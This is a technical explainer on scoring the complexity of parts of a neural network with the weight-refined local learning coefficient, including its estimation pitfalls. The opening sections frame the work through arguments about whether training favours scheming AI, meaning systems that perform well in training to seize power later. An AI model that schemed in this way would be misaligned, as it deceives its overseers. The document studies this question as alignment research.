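# Measuring the complexity of parts of a neural network without assuming it is modular

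## What it means to ask how complex one part of a network is

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Two networks with the same number of weights can store very different amounts of information in them, and a complexity measure is meant to estimate that amount. Most such measures score a whole network. A smaller line of research aims to score one part at a time, including parts that depend on the rest of the network.

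One reason to score the complexity of a part is a dispute about which goals training would instill in advanced AI systems. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether such systems might be schemers, meaning systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Some arguments for expecting schemers appeal to simplicity. Very many different final goals would give a system a reason to scheme, so training could settle on a simple one, whereas the goal the developers intended may be complicated. If training favors simple algorithms, it would then lean toward schemers.

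Carlsmith gives these arguments little independent weight and complains that people who make them are often vague about what "simple" means. One possible meaning is the length of the code a programmer would need to write out the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, but that length depends on the language. Carlsmith therefore prefers "parameter simplicity", on which an algorithm is simpler if the network uses fewer parameters (weights) to encode it. This definition doesn't require anyone to rewrite the algorithm as code. It also suggests why training might favor simplicity, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that improves performance. Carlsmith leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity.

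The measurement has to apply to a part of the network. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, treated a system's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimization procedure, and its goal. In his analysis, schemers differ from other systems only in the goal term. A total for the whole network would not isolate that term, since two networks' totals could differ for reasons unrelated to their goals. Using the parameter-based reading in this argument means asking how much of the network's capacity goes to the goal alone, if one can single out any weights that encode it.

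### Weights, loss and circuits

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on given data. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In base 2, the negative logarithm is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and about ten bits for a probability of 1/1000. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to lower the loss. People often picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. In this picture, a trained network sits at or near the bottom of a basin.

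Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, describes the design as a set of components that share one channel, the residual stream. The stream holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. Every component reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The two main kinds of component are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. Two of its weight matrices determine how strongly each position draws on each other position, and two more determine what information is moved. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately.

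Several components often act together. In the best-known case, an attention head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. A second head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The two heads form a circuit, which is a set of components and the paths of information flow between them that together produce some behavior.

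For scoring purposes, any subset of the weights counts as a component, whether or not it works independently of the rest. A component can be one attention head, a whole layer, or every third weight in the list.

### Dividing the weights and finding modules

You can divide the weights of any network into parts, because a list of numbers can be split anywhere. This doesn't make the network modular, which would mean that it consists of parts that each do a separable job and interact little. Finding out whether a network is modular takes an experiment.

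Even a very small network can do two jobs without having a separate part for each. For example, a network might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two outputs, the first of which should equal *a* and the second *b*. Two neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum, sit between the inputs and outputs. The first neuron computes *a* + *b* and the second computes *a* − *b*. The first output is half the sum of the two neurons, which is *a*, and the second is half their difference, which is *b*. Both neurons take part in both jobs. Without the first neuron, the outputs become (*a* − *b*)/2 and (*b* − *a*)/2, so both jobs fail. Slightly changing any one of the four weights leading into the neurons also changes both outputs. There are 127 ways to split the network's eight weights into two groups, and none of them separates the two jobs.

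Large networks show the same kind of sharing. Barez and colleagues note that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, and whole components overlap too. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) tested five language models of two to four billion parameters on six tasks, from addition to multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they identified a circuit, made up of the attention heads and MLP blocks that contributed most, and switched it off. If the circuits were specific, switching off a task's own circuit should hurt that task far more than switching off another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only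 about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so they poorly describe how the network does the task in general.

Other results favor modularity, at least at some level of description. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that, in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, tasks that engage the same brain network in people, such as language tasks or social reasoning, also draw on overlapping sets of a model's most influential neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied a test from neuroscience called double dissociation. Two functions pass if damage to one part impairs the first and spares the second, while damage to another part does the reverse. In one type of small recurrent network, trained on eleven cognitive tasks, they compared two tasks with no computation in common. Their index of separation was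 0.00 when they removed sets of neurons, 0.37 when they first rotated the space of neuron activity and removed directions in that space, and 0.47 when they allowed a wider class of transformations.

The toy network has the same hidden structure. The sum of its two neurons carries only *a*, and their difference carries only *b*, so the two jobs can be separated by combining neurons. This doesn't divide the weights, though, because the separate pieces are directions in the network's activity, and each of the four incoming weights still affects both. A researcher who wants to score one attention head has to accept that the architecture sets the head's boundary, and that the weights inside it may be doing several jobs, or a share of a job that other heads also do.

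### A score for the whole network

The local learning coefficient was first a measure of whole networks, and later work restricts it to parts. It is based on degeneracy, the extent to which the weights can change without changing the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) quantified degeneracy in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, drawing on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings can produce the same behavior.

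Take a low point of the loss landscape, call it *w*\*, and a small ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss. Choose a tolerance *t* and let V(*t*) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within *t* of the loss at *w*\*. As *t* goes to zero this volume shrinks, and for small *t* it follows the law

V(*t*) ≈ *c* · *t*^λ · (−log *t*)^(*m*−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number *m* is the multiplicity. In the simplest cases *m* = 1, and V(*t*) is proportional to *t*^λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many almost-as-good settings remain even at a strict tolerance. The network is then more degenerate and, by this measure, simpler.

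In the regular case, which classical statistics assumes, the loss rises quadratically in each of *d* independent directions. If we set the minimum loss to zero and measure the weights from *w*\*, the loss is w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d². The loss is then within *t* of the minimum at any setting whose distance from *w*\* is less than √*t*. The volume of a *d*-dimensional ball grows as the *d*-th power of its radius, so V(*t*) is proportional to *t*^(*d*/2) and λ = *d*/2, which is 1 for two weights.

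Lau and colleagues compare this case with a degenerate loss in two weights, w₁²w₂⁴. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its lowest points form a cross along the two axes instead of a single point. The area with loss below *t*, within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, is 8*t*^(1/4) − 4*t*^(1/2). For small *t* the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region fills 19% of the square in the degenerate example and less than 0.01% in the regular bowl.

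λ can also be interpreted as a number of bits. Halving an already small tolerance leaves a fraction 2^(−λ) of the low-loss volume, so specifying the new region within the old one takes about λ more bits. That is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for the degenerate example.

The steepness of the basin affects only the constant *c*. If the bowl were a hundred times steeper, locating its low-loss region would take the same number of extra bits at every tolerance, whereas the number of bits due to λ keeps growing as the tolerance tightens. This is why degeneracy matters more than curvature in the theory.

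### Why the parameter count is too high

In the regular case, the LLC is half the number of weights. For neural networks, half the number of weights is only an upper limit on the LLC, and usually a loose one. The toy network with two jobs has eight weights, four leading into its neurons and four leading out. Its outputs depend only on the product of two 2-by-2 matrices, which has four entries. Doubling all the incoming weights and halving all the outgoing ones leaves the outputs unchanged, and there are four independent directions in which changes to the weights cancel out like this. With squared error as the loss, and inputs that vary independently, the loss rises only in the other four directions. The LLC is therefore 4/2 = 2, rather than the 8/2 = 4 we would get by counting weights.

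The count also doesn't reflect the effects of training, because it is the same for every network of the same design, before and after training. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, contrast a network that memorizes its training data, using a large fraction of its weights, with one that reaches the same loss by a general solution that needs few of them. A useful measure should give these two networks different values.

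Urdshals and colleagues also proved a theorem that ties the learning coefficient to description length, the number of bits needed to transmit data. A sender wants to transmit *n* data points to a receiver who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. The sender first transmits a weight setting and then the data, in a code based on that network's predictions. Better predictions make the second part shorter, but specifying the weights more precisely makes the first part longer. A setting surrounded by a large volume of near-equivalents needs little precision, so it gets a short code. The best tolerance turns out to shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, because *n* data points cannot justify a finer distinction. Putting *t* = 1/*n* into the volume law gives the cost of the weights, and the total excess over an ideal code is

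λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded term.

For the toy network and a million data points, the leading term is about 40 bits. The regular formula, which counts all eight weights, would give 80.

The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly. Real text and language models don't strictly meet either condition, so for them the formula helps explain what the LLC means but doesn't guarantee a code length.

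With that caution, the LLC gives a workable meaning to Carlsmith's phrase about the parameters a network "uses". Twice the LLC behaves like an effective number of parameters, and it can be a fraction because a weight may matter only a little or only in combination with others. The definition doesn't involve a programming language, but the architecture plays a similar role, since an algorithm is simple if many of that architecture's weight settings implement it. Depending on the architecture seems easier to defend than choosing Python, because the architecture is what training has to work with. The data matter too, because changing them changes the loss and can change λ.

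The theory also gives one reason why learning might favor low scores. In Bayesian learning, where data shift probability among weight settings, regions with lower free energy get more probability. Free energy combines fit and complexity, and for large *n* it is roughly *n* times the loss plus λ log *n*, where λ is the LLC. If two regions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC therefore gets more probability. Ordinary training by gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so applying this preference to real networks requires a further assumption.

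The LLC, as Lau and colleagues defined it, lets every weight vary. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines the weight-refined LLC, which lets only a chosen component's weights vary and keeps the others fixed.

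## Restricting the measure to a chosen set of weights

To score a single component, Wang and colleagues kept the shrinking-volume rule behind the LLC and applied it to fewer weights. They write the space of all weight settings as W = U × V, where V covers the component's weights and U covers all the rest. The trained network *w*\* then splits into *u*\*, the trained values of the weights in U, and *v*\*, the trained values of the weights in V. The definition has four steps:

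1. Hold every weight outside the component at its trained value, so that U stays at *u*\*.
2. Take a small ball around *v*\* in which no setting of the component has a lower loss than *v*\*.
3. Choose a tolerance *t*, and let vol(*t*) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within *t* of the loss at *v*\*.
4. Halve the tolerance, and compare the volume that remains with the volume before.

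The weight-refined LLC comes from the limit of this comparison as *t* goes to zero:

λ(V) = −lim log₂ [vol(*t*/2) / vol(*t*)].

The restricted measure is the exponent λ of the volume law in the previous section when the law is applied to the component's weights alone. If the chosen set V contains all the weights, the measure is the ordinary LLC. The "volume" is a length for a component with one weight and an area for a component with two. An attention head can have thousands of weights, in which case its volume is in a space of thousands of dimensions.

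The interpretation in bits still applies. For a receiver who already knows *u*\* exactly, each halving of the tolerance for extra loss takes about λ(V) more bits. If a head scores 20, ten halvings take about 200 bits and cut the extra loss by a factor of about a thousand. The score doesn't include the bits needed to find the low-loss region before the first halving, or the bits needed to specify *u*\*.

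Watanabe's upper limit of half the number of weights, which *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) restates, also applies to the restricted measure, so the measure is at most *k*/2 for a component with *k* weights.

The toy network from the previous section, which copies two inputs to two outputs through two shared neurons, shows how much the choice of component matters. The whole network scores 2. If V contains only the four weights leading into the neurons, the outgoing weights are frozen and can't compensate for a change, so the loss rises quadratically in four directions and the score is 4/2 = 2. The four outgoing weights also score 2. If V instead contains the first neuron's two incoming and two outgoing weights, doubling the incoming pair and halving the outgoing pair leaves the outputs unchanged. One direction is therefore free, and the neuron scores 3/2. The other neuron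 also scores 3/2. The scores of the parts therefore total 4 if we divide the network by layers and 3 if we divide it by neurons.

### Scoring a component on other data

Wang and colleagues also compute the loss on data from another distribution *q*′, such as a collection of computer code, instead of the training distribution *q*. They leave the trained weights as they are and follow the same steps. If every weight may vary, the result is the data-refined LLC. A researcher can also restrict both the weights and the data, for example to score one attention head on code. Wang and colleagues interpret this combined score as the information a component holds about the patterns in *q*′.

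Suppose the second input to the toy network is always zero in the new data. On the original data, the weight from that input to the first neuron scores 1/2, because changing it changes the outputs. On the new data, this weight is always multiplied by zero, so it can take any value and scores 0. The score of the whole network falls from 2 to 1.

Scores on different kinds of data need not add up to the score on the original data either. The first neuron, with all four of its weights, scores 1 when the second input is always zero and 1 when the first input is always zero. These total 2, but the neuron scores 3/2 on the original data. Its outgoing weights matter for both kinds of data, so the total counts them twice.

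The new loss can also use another network's predictions. In one analysis, Wang and colleagues measured how far a two-layer transformer's predictions diverged from those of a one-layer transformer. A component's score then reflects the patterns that the one-layer transformer can predict.

Changing the data causes a problem because the definition requires a local minimum. A network trained to a minimum of the loss on *q* will usually not be at a minimum for *q*′. Some small change to the component would then lower the loss on *q*′, so the ball that step 2 requires doesn't exist. If we skip that step and apply the formula anyway, the settings within *t* of the trained loss form a thin slab with thickness proportional to *t*, and the formula returns 1 however many weights the component has. Wang and colleagues list the local minimum requirement as one of their method's limitations, since they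 have no clear way to confirm in practice that a network has reached one.

### What the definition assumes

Restricting the weights is safer than changing the data because if the whole network is at a local minimum, so is every component. Varying one component reaches only some of the settings that varying everything would reach. But checking components one at a time cannot show that the whole network is at a minimum, because every component can be at a minimum when the network is not. For example, if two weights *a* and *b* are both at zero and the loss is *a*² + *b*² − 3*ab*, moving either weight alone raises the loss, but moving both to 1 lowers it from 0 to −1.

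The definition requires the minimum, a chosen subset of weights, fixed values for the other weights, and a loss. The subset doesn't have to do a separable job, so the measure can be used on networks that aren't modular. For the same reason, being able to score a component is not evidence that it is a natural unit.

### Three losses with two weights

Three small examples show how the scores of parts can compare with the score of the whole. In each, *a* and *b* are weights (not inputs), both equal zero, and the lowest possible loss is zero. Each part is a single weight.

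Suppose first that the loss is *a*² + *b*². With *b* frozen at zero, the loss is below *t* when *a* lies between −√*t* and √*t*. This interval has length 2√*t*, so the score of *a* is 1/2, and by symmetry the score of *b* is also 1/2. When both weights vary, the low-loss region is a disc of area π*t*, so the joint score is 1, the sum of the two separate scores.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proved that the scores always add when the loss is a sum of two functions that share no weights. The proof replaces the volume with the integral of e^(−*n* · loss) over the weights. As *n* grows, this integral shrinks like *n*^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors. If the loss is f(*a*) + g(*b*), the integral is the product of one integral over *a* and another over *b*, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Multiplying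 powers of *n* adds their exponents, so the scores λ add. The same proof works when *a* and *b* each stand for thousands of weights.

This result gives a condition under which one could justify a sum like Evan Hubinger's, which has a separate term for a system's goal. If we measure complexity with the LLC, the terms add up to the total when changes to each set of weights contribute separately to the loss. Weights that jointly determine what a network does will often violate this condition.

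Scores can also add up when the loss doesn't separate, so matching totals don't prove that two parts are independent. With the loss *a*² + *ab* + *b*², the best value of *a* depends on *b*. If *b* moves to 0.1, the best *a* is −0.05. The low-loss region is now a tilted ellipse, but its area is still proportional to *t*, so the joint score is still 1, and *a* and *b* still score 1/2 each.

Now let the loss be (*a* + *b*)². With *b* frozen at zero, this is again *a*², so *a* scores 1/2, and by symmetry so does *b*. When both can move, an opposite change in *b* can cancel any change in *a*, so the low-loss region is a strip along the line *a* + *b* = 0. As *t* falls, the strip's width shrinks in proportion to √*t* but its length does not shrink. The joint score is therefore 1/2, while the separate scores add up to 1.

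The loss *a*²*b*² behaves differently. With *b* frozen at zero, the loss is zero whatever the value of *a*. The volume doesn't shrink when *t* halves, the ratio of volumes is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Both weights therefore score 0. When both can move, the loss stays low only if at least one of them stays close to zero. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region is a cross with area

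4√*t* + 2√*t* · log(1/*t*),

where the logarithm is natural. The joint score is 1/2, and the logarithm in the second term means that the multiplicity is 2. Lin gives the same values in a general rule for products of functions that share no weights.

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the low-loss region fills about 0.008% of the square for *a*² + *b*², 1% for (*a* + *b*)² and 5.6% for *a*²*b*². The last two regions differ in size but have the same exponent.

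The mismatches arise because freezing the other weights has two opposite effects. It prevents them from compensating for a change, which makes a part look more tightly constrained than it is in the whole network, as with (*a* + *b*)². Freezing also supplies the exact values of the other weights without adding to the part's score. With *a*²*b*², fixing *b* at exactly zero removes every constraint on *a*, but the joint score has to count the constraint that keeps one of the weights near zero.

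### The interaction term

We can record the mismatch as an interaction term, which is the joint score of two parts minus the sum of their separate scores:

interaction = λ(A and B together) − λ(A) − λ(B).

The joint score needs no new definition, since V can contain the weights of both parts. Wang and colleagues estimated one such score for a pair of induction heads. For the three losses, the values are:

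| Loss, with both weights at zero | *a* alone | *b* alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (*a* + *b*)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| *a*²*b*² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |

In the toy network, the interaction between the two layers is 2 − 4 = −2, and the interaction between the two neurons is 2 − 3 = −1. The network and its loss are the same in both cases, so the interaction depends on how we divide the weights.

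The interaction can also depend on the coordinates. For the loss (*a* + *b*)², we can replace *a* and *b* with their sum *s* = *a* + *b* and difference *d* = *a* − *b*. The loss is then *s*², so *s* scores 1/2, *d* scores 0, and the interaction disappears. The joint score is still 1/2, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates doesn't alter the exponent. A negative interaction between two attention heads might likewise disappear if their weights were divided differently, but we can't tell from the architecture what that division would be.

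### Duplicated heads

The loss (*a* + *b*)² is a simple model of two attention heads that add the same thing to the residual stream, so the loss depends only on their total. When we score one head with the other frozen, it has to supply exactly its own share of the total, so each head gets the full score of 1/2. With ten such heads, the separate scores would total 5, while the joint score would still be 1/2. Adding up the heads' separate scores would therefore make a network with many redundant heads look very complex.

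In this model, opposite changes cancel exactly because each contribution is proportional to a weight. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, worked out a case where they cancel imperfectly. The case is a statistical model equivalent to picking one of two coins, tossing it twice and counting the tails. Each coin has a weight that sets its bias, and a third weight sets the probability of picking the first coin. The data come from a fair coin, and both coins in the model are also set to be fair.

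Biasing one coin changes the average number of tails, so each coin's weight scores 1/2 on its own. The third weight scores 0, because it makes no difference which of two fair coins the model picks. Biasing the coins equally in opposite directions keeps the average the same but makes zero or two tails slightly more common. This raises the loss in proportion to the fourth power of the bias, which contributes 1/4 to the joint score. The direction that changes the average contributes another 1/2, so the joint score is 3/4, as Kurumadani found. That is 1/4 less than the separate scores, which total 1.

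An attention head's output isn't proportional to its weights either. As with the coins, two duplicate heads would probably have a joint score higher than one head's score but lower than the sum of their separate scores.

### Heads that work only together

The loss *a*²*b*² can model a pair of attention heads in which the second uses the first's output, as in the induction circuit. Let *a* be how strongly the early head writes information about previous tokens and *b* how strongly the later head reads it, so that their effect on the model's output is *ab*. Suppose both strengths are zero and any effect would make predictions worse. Changing either strength alone leaves the loss unchanged, because *ab* stays zero. Each head therefore scores 0 on its own, and only the joint score shows that the data constrain the pair.

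This describes a dormant pair, but in a working circuit the product has to equal some useful value, which we can take to be 1. The loss is then (*ab* − 1)², and both weights might be 1. With *b* frozen, the loss is (*a* − 1)², so *a* scores 1/2, and so does *b* with *a* frozen. The joint score is also 1/2, because making *a* larger and *b* smaller can leave the product unchanged. The interaction is therefore −1/2, the same as for duplicated heads, so we cannot tell from a negative interaction whether two heads do the same job twice or depend on each other to do it at all.

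*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a family of networks with the same kind of switch. Each network multiplies its input by a weight *a*, raises the result to a power *r* of at least 2, and multiplies that by a second weight *b*. The whole network scores 1/(2*r*) if the correct output is always zero, and 1/2 if it is any other function the network can produce. With *r* = 2 and a target of zero, the score is 1/4, and the loss has the same form as the degenerate example w₁²w₂⁴ in the previous section. When both weights are zero, each scores 0 on its own, so the interaction is +1/4. For a nonzero target, each weight scores 1/2 on its own, so the interaction is −1/2.

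The toy network shows the same switch with more weights. If it has to output zero for every input and all eight of its weights are zero, freezing either layer keeps the output at zero whatever the other layer's weights are, so both layers score 0. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, quotes the known learning coefficient for linear networks of this kind with a zero target, which is 3*d*²/8 when there are *d* inputs, *d* neurons and *d* outputs and *d* is even. For the toy network *d* = 2, so the joint score is 3/2 and the interaction between the layers is +3/2, compared with −2 when the same network copies its inputs.

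### A part can score higher than the whole

In all the examples so far, the whole scores at least as high as each of its parts. This is not a general rule. Take four weights *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, all at zero, with the loss

(*p*² + *q*² + *r*² − *s*)².

Let the component consist of *p*, *q* and *r*. With *s* frozen at zero, the loss is the fourth power of the distance from the origin. It is below *t* inside a ball of radius *t*^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to *t*^(3/4), so the component's score is 3/4. When *s* can also vary, it can match any small change in the sum of squares. For every setting of the other three weights, the loss is below *t* on an interval of *s* values of length 2√*t*, so the joint score is only 1/2. The score of *s* alone is also 1/2, which makes the interaction −3/4.

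Under the bits interpretation, this means it can take more bits to refine a component inside a frozen network than to refine the whole network. A high score for one head therefore doesn't set a lower limit on the complexity of the whole network.

Kurumadani cites a theorem of Watanabe's that limits the score of the whole under a strict condition. If the loss stays exactly at its minimum however the weights in V vary near *v*\*, with the weights in U held at *u*\*, then the whole scores at most half the number of weights in U. For *a*²*b*² this gives an upper limit of 1/2, which is the actual score. In the coin model, the weight that sets how often the model picks each coin can vary in this way, so the other two weights give an upper limit of 1. The actual score is 3/4.

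### Dividing a joint score among the parts

Someone who wants the scores of parts to add up could start from the joint score and divide it. Game theory has a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members, called the Shapley value. Applying it here is an illustration, not an established method. We start with every weight frozen at its trained value and release the parts one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in the joint score when we release it, and we average these credits over all possible orders. With two parts, the share of *a* is

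½ · λ(*a*) + ½ · [λ(*a* and *b* together) − λ(*b*)].

For *a*² + *b*², each weight adds 1/2 whether we release it first or second, so each gets a share of 1/2. For (*a* + *b*)², the weight we release first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. For *a*²*b*², the first weight adds nothing and the second adds 1/2, so each gets 1/4.

The shares always add up to the joint score, but they lose information about how the weights interact. A duplicated pair and a dormant pair receive the same shares, even though their interactions have opposite signs. Shares can also be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as amounts of complexity. If the four-weight example had five squared weights instead of three, those five would score 5/4 together and the whole would still score 1/2, so the share of *s* would be −1/8.

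The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parts. The two-layer transformer that Wang and colleagues studied has 16 attention heads, so exact shares for all of them would require a joint score for every nonempty set of heads, or 65,535 scores. Measuring only single heads and pairs would take 136 scores, but it could miss complexity that appears only in larger sets. For example, with the loss *a*²*b*²*c*² and all three weights at zero, every single weight and every pair scores 0, while the three together score 1/2.

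## Estimating the score, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Applying the definition directly would require measuring low-loss volumes in a space with thousands of dimensions, at smaller and smaller tolerances, which isn't feasible for an attention head. Wang and colleagues instead adapted a method that Lau and colleagues developed for whole networks. They make many small random changes to the component's weights, favoring changes that keep the loss low, and measure how much the loss rises on average.

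### From a volume to an average

The method draws settings *v* of the component's weights at random, with probability proportional to

exp[−*n*β · ℓ(*v*) − (γ/2) · |*v* − *v*\*|²].

Here ℓ(*v*) is the loss when the component has the weights *v* and every other weight keeps its trained value. The number *n*β is the number of data points times a constant β, and a larger *n*β makes the draws favor low loss more strongly. The number γ is the strength of a pull back towards the trained weights *v*\*. The pull replaces the small ball in the definition. The estimate is

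λ̂(V) = *n*β · [average of ℓ(*v*) over the draws − ℓ(*v*\*)].

The factor *n*β follows from the volume law. If the volume with loss within *t* of the minimum is proportional to *t*^λ, the volume with extra loss close to *t* is proportional to *t*^(λ−1). Without the pull, the draws weight this volume by e^(−*n*β*t*), and the average extra loss is λ/(*n*β), so multiplying it by *n*β gives λ.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log *n*. The average error then goes to zero as *n* grows, by a theorem of Watanabe's that Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) restate in *From Global to Local*. The theorem assumes that draws come from a bounded region, and Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that a pull does not strictly meet this condition.

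For attention heads, Wang and colleagues set *n*β to 30, which is roughly *n*/log *n* for 150 data points, so their estimate is 30 times the average extra loss. A head scores 3 if the random changes raise the loss by an average of 0.1 per token, measured in natural logarithms.

### Drawing the samples

The draws come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. It starts at the trained weights and repeats five operations, where ε is the step size:

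1. Pick a random batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the slope for each weight in the component.
2. Move the weights downhill by *n*βε/2 times the gradient.
3. Move them back towards *v*\* by γε/2 times their distance from it.
4. Add random noise with variance ε to each weight.
5. Record the loss on a batch of data.

To score a component, Wang and colleagues applied these updates only to its weights. They used a step size of 0.001 and γ = 200, and ran four separate chains of 200 draws for each estimate.

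With these settings, each step's pull removes a tenth of a weight's distance from its trained value, and the noise moves the weight by about 0.03. If the weight has no effect on the loss, the two balance at a typical distance of 1/√γ, or about 0.07, from that value. After about ten steps, the chain's position barely depends on where it started, so 200 draws are enough for such a weight. Wang and colleagues kept the early draws, taken while the weights are still close to *v*\*, but this lowers the estimate by only about 3% in nearly flat directions.

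A weaker pull would need much longer chains. With γ = 1 and the same step size, a weight in a flat direction would take about 2,000 steps to become independent of its starting point. But Lau and colleagues warn that a strong pull can overwhelm the signal from the loss. When runs go wrong, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10 with smaller steps and longer chains, although they used γ = 100 for a small language model.

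### The estimate for one weight

The effect of the pull is easy to calculate for a component with one weight. Let *v* be its distance from the trained value and suppose the extra loss is *c* · *v*², where *c* says how steep the basin is. The true score is 1/2 for every *c* above zero. The draws follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2*n*βc + γ), so the average extra loss is *c* times this variance and the estimate is

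*n*βc / (2*n*βc + γ).

This approaches 1/2 only when 2*n*βc is much larger than γ. With the attention-head settings it depends heavily on *c*:

| Steepness *c* | True score | Estimate with perfect sampling | Estimate with SGLD steps of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 0.48 | no stable value |

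The last column accounts for the finite step size but ignores the extra noise from using batches of data. In a steep basin, each downhill step overshoots the bottom, which inflates the estimate. At *c* = 50, the estimate is more than four times the highest score a single weight can have. When *c* is above about 63, every step lands farther from the bottom than the one before, and the chain diverges. Lau and colleagues describe the same symptoms in practice and call the step size the most important setting.

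A direction counts for half of its true score when *c* = γ/(2*n*β), which is about 3.3 here. At that steepness, moving the weight by 0.07 raises the loss by about 0.017. So if the steps are small enough, the estimate is roughly half the number of independent directions in which a change of 0.07 raises the loss by more than 0.017, plus a fractional count for shallower directions. Many shallow directions can still add up, but to far less than their true score. A component with 30,000 independent weights, all with *c* = 0.01, would get an estimate of about 45 instead of 15,000.

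The estimate therefore measures sensitivity to changes of a particular size, whereas the exact score is defined in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero. This may be an advantage, because many directions that hardly matter in a real network probably still have a tiny effect on the loss, and the exact score would count each of them in full if the effect is quadratic. But the interpretation in bits from the previous section applies to the exact score, so we can't assume that a head with an estimate of 20 needs 20 more bits each time the tolerance halves.

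### Rescaling two weights

Because the estimate depends on steepness, it can change when the function that the network computes does not. Take the working pair from the previous section, with loss (*ab* − 1)². The network computes the same product at *a* = *b* = 1 as at *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, and each weight's true score is 1/2 in both places. At the second setting, with *b* frozen at 0.1, the loss is 0.01 · (*a* − 10)². With *a* frozen at 10, it is 100 · (*b* − 0.1)². With perfect sampling and the attention-head settings, the estimates are:

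| Setting | *a* alone | *b* alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.0015 |
| True score, either setting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

From the estimates at the second setting, we would conclude that nearly all the complexity is in *b*. The interaction term also almost disappears, even though neither weight can do the job without the other. When the pull is strong and the loss is roughly quadratic, every estimate is close to *n*β/γ times the sum of the steepness values of the component's weights, and such sums add up across parts automatically. Estimates for two heads could therefore add up to the estimate for the pair because of the settings, even if the heads are not independent.

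Attention heads allow this kind of rescaling, because the two matrices that determine what information a head moves affect its output only through their product. Scoring the head as a unit doesn't remove the problem, since the joint estimate in the example also changes, from 0.19 to 0.48.

Lau and colleagues proved that rescaling doesn't affect the exact LLC, and tested whether it affects the estimate. They took a small network, multiplied one layer by a factor and divided the next layer by it. The estimates stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling. Someone with an ordinary trained network doesn't know which factors to correct for, so the sampler would have to learn the step sizes. Even a perfect sampler wouldn't change the numbers in the table above, because they come from the pull.

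Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the size of their estimates in transformers but have reason to believe the order is right, meaning that a head with a higher estimate than another should also have a higher true score. The one-weight formula shows that the order can be wrong. A component with two independent weights, both with *c* = 0.01, has a true score of 1 and an estimate of 0.003, while a component with one weight and *c* = 100 has a true score of 1/2 and an estimate of 0.48. The order is more likely to be right among heads in the same layer of one network, which have the same shape and training, than between different kinds of component or different networks.

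### Networks that are not at a minimum

Both the definition and the estimator assume that the trained weights are at a local minimum. Wang and colleagues note that this is unlikely to hold for most of their estimates, because they made them throughout training.

Suppose moving one weight a distance *v* from its trained value adds *v*² + *gv* to the loss, where *g* is the slope at the trained value. The draws drift downhill, which lowers their average loss. With the attention-head settings and perfect sampling, the estimate is about 0.12 − 3.1*g*², which is negative when the slope is steeper than about 0.2. In a direction with a slope but no curvature, the estimate is −4.5*g*². If the loss curves downwards, as at the top of a ridge, the estimate is negative even without a slope. If the coefficient of *v*² is below about −3.3, the pull towards the trained value is too weak to hold the weight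 in place.

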